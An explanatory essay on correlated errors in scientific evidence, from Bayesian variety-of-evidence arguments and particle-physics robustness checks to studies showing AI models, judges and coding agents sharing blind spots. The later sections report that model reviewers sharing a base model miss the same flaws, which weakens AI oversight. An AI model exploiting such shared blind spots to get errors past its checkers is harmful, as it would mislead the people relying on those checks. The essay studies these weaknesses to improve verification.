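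Physicists can rarely test for a shared error in a measured value by changing the true value and checking whether the experiments still get the same result. For example, the LEP experiments agreed on 2.98 neutrino types, but nobody could collect Z bosons with a different number of types to see whether they would still agree on 2.98.

Staley adds that physicists have to choose between combining results that agree and using the agreement to support the assumptions behind them. CDF combined three separate searches into one result, with a probability of 0.0026 that background alone would produce it. That figure is correct only if the assumptions behind all three searches are correct, so the agreement between the searches cannot also serve as proof of those assumptions. With three searches, though, some evidence would survive if one of them failed.

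### When varied evidence confirms less

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that two reports from the same instrument can be better evidence than one report from each of two independent instruments. Their instruments are either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive report at random with probability $a$, whatever the truth. Two instruments then confirm a claim more strongly than one instrument used twice only if

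$$(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac12$$

In one of their examples, $a$ and $r$ are both 0.2, so the left side is 0.64. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 80%, while one positive report from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. A useless instrument that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works. There is less reason to trust either of two instruments that have each given only one report.

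This is an exception to the rule that varied evidence is better, but it probably matters little for rival physics collaborations. The inequality holds whenever $a$ or $r$ is above one half. Junk and Lyons say that nearly all the results particle physicists publish are reliable, which would put $r$ well above one half. A faulty calibration also tends to err in the same direction, so $a$ would be close to 1 for a claim that the error favours. Repeating the measurement with the same detector would then not help reveal the fault.

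Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, changed the model so that unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. Complete independence was then better than complete dependence. Between those extremes, more independence still did not always strengthen confirmation, although Claveau and Grenier note that such exceptions occur only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) also objects that an unreliable instrument in both models provides no information. Real detectors are seldom that bad. One whose energy scale is off by 1% is biased but still very informative.

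### Ruling out explanations one at a time

Schupbach thinks that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen from one plant and suspected that the grains' unusual shape caused it. He then saw it in other pollen and in powdered minerals, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the best remaining explanation was that invisible molecules were pushing the particles.

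Brown's tests with pollen and with minerals were not independent in any of the senses above. They had almost everything in common except the particles, so a flaw in one would have been a good reason to distrust the other. The mineral test was valuable because it could distinguish between two explanations. Brown should have seen the motion in minerals if molecules caused it, but not if a vital force did.

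Schupbach's general condition is that a new test helps if the favoured claim strongly predicts a positive result and a surviving rival explanation strongly predicts a negative one. Let $E$ be the results so far, $H$ the claim and $H'$ a rival that is incompatible with it. If $H$ predicts the new result and the result eliminates $H'$, then

$$P(H \mid E, \text{new result}) \;\ge\; \frac{P(H \mid E)}{1-P(H' \mid E)}$$

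The gain from ruling out a rival explanation depends mainly on how probable that explanation was before the test. In the Bayesian example, the common fault had a probability of 8.1% after two confirmations, and eliminating it would raise the probability that the particle exists from 90.5% to at least 98.6%. So the best third experiment is one that tests for the most likely remaining fault, even if it uses the same building, beam and software as the others.

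The pion measurements are a fair test of this view. KLOE and BESIII both used Phokhara, so their agreement could not rule out an error in its photon calculation. CMD-3 did not need that calculation, so its agreement with BaBar's 2026 result is evidence against such an error at BaBar, although both experiments still depend on theory for how pions radiate.

Stegenga and Menon accept Schupbach's criticism that independence does not justify the strongest conclusions people draw from agreement, but they maintain that conditional independence is enough to guarantee some gain. The two views are compatible, since Stegenga and Menon give a sufficient condition for that gain and Schupbach describes how scientists choose experiments.

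A harder problem for Schupbach is that nobody can design a test to eliminate a rival explanation until someone has thought of that explanation. Physicists at LEP, for example, could not have planned a check for the focusing of Bhabha electrons. The older advice to use very different methods is still useful here, because an experiment that differs from earlier ones in many ways may eliminate faults that nobody has listed, though physicists will not know which ones. Staley makes a similar point about CDF, where a second procedure could reassure colleagues who worried about assumptions that the team had never thought to test.

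### Results that depend on simulation

Particle physicists often vary the simulation instead of building another experiment. In *Tune In and Find Out*, Boge extends Schupbach's account to this practice. Some simulation programs treat the field between quarks as a string that stretches and tears, and others gather the quarks into clusters. If a measurement hardly changes when physicists switch between these programs, it does not depend much on either picture. Boge calls this conceptual robustness.

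He distinguishes it from methodological robustness, in which physicists change how they use the simulation. They might simulate many values of a quantity and see which best matches the data, or calculate as much as possible directly from theory and use simulated events only to describe the detector's response. Parametric robustness means the result survives a change in the program's adjustable settings.

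These checks each rule out particular explanations, but none avoids simulation entirely. The theory-based method still takes the detector's response from simulated events, so an error in Geant4 could affect it too. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) questions more generally how far Schupbach's account applies when the things being varied are models.

Boge (2021), in *Why trust a simulation?*, argues that physicists can trust a simulation's results without believing that it describes nature. His evidence is that each LHC collaboration keeps several sets of values for the same program's settings and uses them for different purposes. If the settings were physical quantities, one set of values should work everywhere. He compares the settings to the adjustable parts of a pressure gauge, which a technician sets so that the gauge reads correctly.

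On this view, agreement between ATLAS and CMS on a top-quark cross section supports the cross section but gives little support to the event generator Pythia. The measured top-quark mass is a generator setting, so agreement on it is strong evidence only that both collaborations found the right setting.

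## AI systems that check each other with shared models and tools

Developers of AI systems also treat agreement as evidence that a result is correct. One system writes a program, a data analysis or a paper, and others review it, repeat it or vote on the answer. Most of these systems run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write answers and code. Developers call a system an agent if it can also plan a task, run code and react to the results. Several agents often run on the same large trained model, called the base model, and a checker is then likely to have the same weaknesses as the system it checks.

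*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that check each other's work in particle physics. One agent receives a short description of a measurement, then plans the analysis, writes the code, estimates the uncertainties and drafts the paper. Other agents review each stage, imitating the levels of review inside a collaboration. All the agents, including the reviewers and arbiters, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A person steps in only once, before the agents uncover the hidden result. Each reviewer starts with its own instructions and a shortened history, which helps it catch chance errors from a single run but protects much less against errors that come from the shared base model.

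Most of the things that AI systems share have a counterpart in physics.

| Shared by AI systems | Physics counterpart | Error they could all inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Geant4 | The same faulty step in every agent's work |
| Training text | Grenoble electron spectra behind the reactor predictions | A false statement that many sources repeat |
| Code libraries and search tools | The two programs that all three pulsar groups used | A bug or a missing document |
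| Task description | Recommendations from joint working groups | An ambiguity that every agent resolves in the same way |
| Test questions and answer key | A shared reference weight | A wrong answer that counts as correct |
| Answers from other systems | Earlier published values of the speed of light | Agreement by imitation |

A physics collaboration can list the programs, versions and reference tables behind a result, and physicists can use that list to estimate ρ. AI companies mostly keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot draw up the same list for AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one test, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

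AI researchers have one advantage over physicists, because they can give several models thousands of questions with known answers and count the errors the models share.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that both got right, since two good models will agree on those anyway. One data set had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. Two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the average was 60%. The other data set had 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. Random picking would give 12.7% agreement, but the average was 42%.

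They then estimated which features of a pair were associated with more agreement. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for the accuracy of each model and for the combination of the two.

| Feature of the pair | Change in agreement, 71 models | Change in agreement, 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
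| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

Among the 71 models, accuracy mattered about six times as much to shared errors as coming from the same company. Choosing a checker from another company therefore gives limited protection, particularly if both models are strong. Part of the effect could come from mistakes in the answer keys, though, because good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

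Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement between two unrelated models that give the right option average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ on questions with $m$ options. Two models that are right 80% of the time on ten-option questions should agree on 64.4% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, κ is (0.800 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.44.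 A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both question sets, κ rose clearly with accuracy.

They also had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with 51% right against 41%. The marks correlated with the similarity between judge and model, at 0.84 on average across the judges and at 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Without a key, a judge tends to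 accept wrong answers that it would have given itself and reject right answers that it would have missed.

Both studies used models from about 2024 and mostly multiple-choice questions, so their percentages may not carry over to today's agents.

### Votes and forecasts in 2026

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 newer models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

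Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody can identify the best model without first marking the answers. The average model scored about 74.6%, so the vote beat a model picked at random. But 15 independent models with that accuracy would have reached a correct majority on about 98% of the questions.

Some of the shared failures came from the test itself. Several of the hardest questions depended on a legal document that the models had not received, others depended on very recent court rulings, and one had a contradictory option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models of similar ability tended to answer alike more than models from the same company did. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company.

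In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, answering each question several times. The deviations of one model's answers from their average were practically uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03), so averaging repeated answers removes that noise. But the errors in different models' averages had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that reduce the influence of extreme values. Averaging across all 15 models did not reduce this error, whereas averaging 15 independent errors would have reduced it by a factor of 3.9. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed little.

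Forecasts are harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A forecast's error is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. By the effective-number formula for correlated measurements, the three forecasts would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

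The events were already over, so the models' training data may have included the outcomes. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and found an average correlation of 0.78 on the remaining 414. Excluding the flagged questions removes the most obvious leaks, but not cases in which the training data contained only partial information about the outcome.

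A bigger problem is that each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and all the forecasts of a question share the same outcome. Suppose the outcome is a coin toss, and two forecasters independently name probabilities that scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias. Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

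### Shared parts or shared difficulty

Two models can be wrong on the same questions because they share training text or a base model, or because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Each scores 60% overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 16% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, which averages to 25%.

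An experiment by Knight and Leveson shows how strong this effect can be. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs and taking the majority result, assuming that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

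Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults they found occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

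The students shared a specification and perhaps some textbooks, but no base model. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistakes. Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The LEP experiments' focusing error did not come from a shared program either.

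Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million further inputs, but two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

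Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle this is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the coding system helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Shared difficulty is therefore a likely cause, but the models could still have learned the same shortcut from the same texts.

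Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. However, without one very bad program, the single-program average would have been about 173, so voting mostly protected against that program.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried to separate the two causes statistically, using much the same kind of test data as Kim and colleagues. They wrote the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

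$$P_{ij} = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Any correlation left over after subtracting these chances is a candidate for shared parts. When they gave every question the same difficulty, most pairs of models had clearly correlated errors. When they let the difficulty vary, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative. This conflicts with Goel and colleagues, who found models only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend.

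But the method can also hide shared errors, because it estimates the difficulty of a question from the same models. If all the models make the same mistake, the calculation treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but correlations among those models appeared once they added models from other companies. Similarly, comparing only experiments that share a calibration can hide an error in that calibration.

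Jo and colleagues did find evidence of shared parts in a larger and more varied set of 451 models. The models formed two clusters that matched who built them better than which subjects they were good at. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors. Test scores alone therefore cannot show how much of the correlation comes from shared parts, so researchers need experiments that change one part and keep the questions the same.

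### Mixing models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM-written programs fail independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. If one program fails $F_1$ of $T$ tests and another independently fails $F_2$, they should share $F_1F_2/T$ failures on average. Two programs that each fail four of ten tests, for example, should share 1.6.

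The overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance, and was only 0.36 higher for two programs from the same model than for two from different models. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average rose to 3.39 and the gap between same-model and different-model pairs to 0.78. Changing the style of instruction made almost no difference. Using a different base model therefore removes some of the overlap, but most of it remains, which could come from hard tests or from training text that the models have in common.

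The researchers also measured how much a five-way vote helped, as a share of the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 44% when the programs came from at least two models and 24% when all five came from one. Single-model votes were still right more often (94% against 91%), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the first screening. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore lower accuracy, and the better choice is a second model that is about as strong but fails differently.

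*Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which two copies of one model worked in sequence. Both copies failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Switching to a different model weakened this correlation, but changing only the vendor did not.

AI reviewers can share blind spots too. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some agents wrote code and others scored it over several rounds. This cut security flaws by up to half, but the reviewers grew less critical over the rounds. Once they had approved a piece of code, they tended to miss flaws that the writer introduced later. Some flaws, including one that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors, got through with several different models.

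Many developers save effort by having a person review only the cases where the models disagree. Every error the models share therefore goes unreviewed, and *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), a study of sorting computer security alerts, found that this problem grew as the models became more accurate.

### Checks that use no model

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates running a program, measuring something new or asking a person who knows the right answer as stronger checks than another model's opinion. The errors of these checks are less correlated with those of the system under test. Proof checkers are the clearest example. Jo and colleagues published their own proofs in a form that can be checked by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so a persuasive but faulty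 argument does not pass.

These checks still cover only what people or models choose to check. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody has to make sure the formal theorem matches what the author claims in words. A test catches errors only in the cases it covers, and models now write many of the tests. *Bounded Loops* warns that a model may leave the same case out of both a program and its test. To measure this shared blind spot directly, it proposes an experiment in which one model plants errors in programs and researchers compare how many get past that model's tests and another model's.

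Rerunning an analysis has a similar limit. It can show that the code never produced a reported number, but it will repeat any error in the code's method. A reference program can also be wrong. Knight and Leveson checked the students' programs against a 28th program, and noted that they would have missed a fault common to all 28. Some of the failures that Ron and colleagues counted came from a different reading of an ambiguous rule about angles, so it is debatable whether the reference program was right.

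### AI agents in particle physics

AI agents now do analysis work in particle physics. *DrSai* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents at BESIII that remeasured ten of the ways the J/ψ particle decays. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports a success rate of over 90% for the system. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex repeated two older CMS measurements of the J/ψ under human supervision, using the models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The ratio of its results to the published ones averaged 1.000 over 39 ranges for proton-proton collisions, with a spread of about 0.2, and 1.16 over six ranges for lead-lead collisions.

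AI agents are more reliable at some physics tasks than others. *Collider-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce published LHC searches using only the papers and public software. Moreno and colleagues report that no agent in that test reliably beat an agent working with a physicist. Stronger models have come out since.

ATLAS has an AI assistant that answers questions by searching the collaboration's documents. *chATLAS* (2026) describes it and also cites Archi, an agent system at CMS. Only a few companies make the strongest models, so the two collaborations' tools likely share some of them. But there is no good evidence yet that ATLAS and CMS have based published results on the same model. An assistant that finds documents also affects a measurement much less than an agent that selects the events.

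Outside the collaborations, Moreno and colleagues have already used Claude on public data from ALEPH, DELPHI and CMS. They used an older version for DELPHI and do not present those results as validated. If AI agents like this measured the same quantity with ALEPH and DELPHI data, the detectors and collisions would be separate, but closely related models would have chosen the events, the backgrounds and the list of uncertainties. The agents would also share the usual physics programs. Codex, for instance, simulated its collisions with Pythia 6 and its detector with Geant4.

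Another problem arises when AI agents repeat old measurements, because they may have been exposed to the original result. The agents of Moreno and colleagues could search the published LEP papers, and the result may also have been in a model's training data. Blind analysis does not undo this exposure, so agreement with a published value is weaker evidence than it would be from a team that had never seen it.

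Before relying on agents, physicists can test them for shared errors by simulating collisions with a decay rate they choose and keep secret, then having agents on different base models measure it. If the agents' results are all off by about the same amount, the agents share an error. The test will not find a fault in the simulation program, because the agents would use the same program to correct their results, and the fault's effects on the simulated data and on the corrections would cancel.
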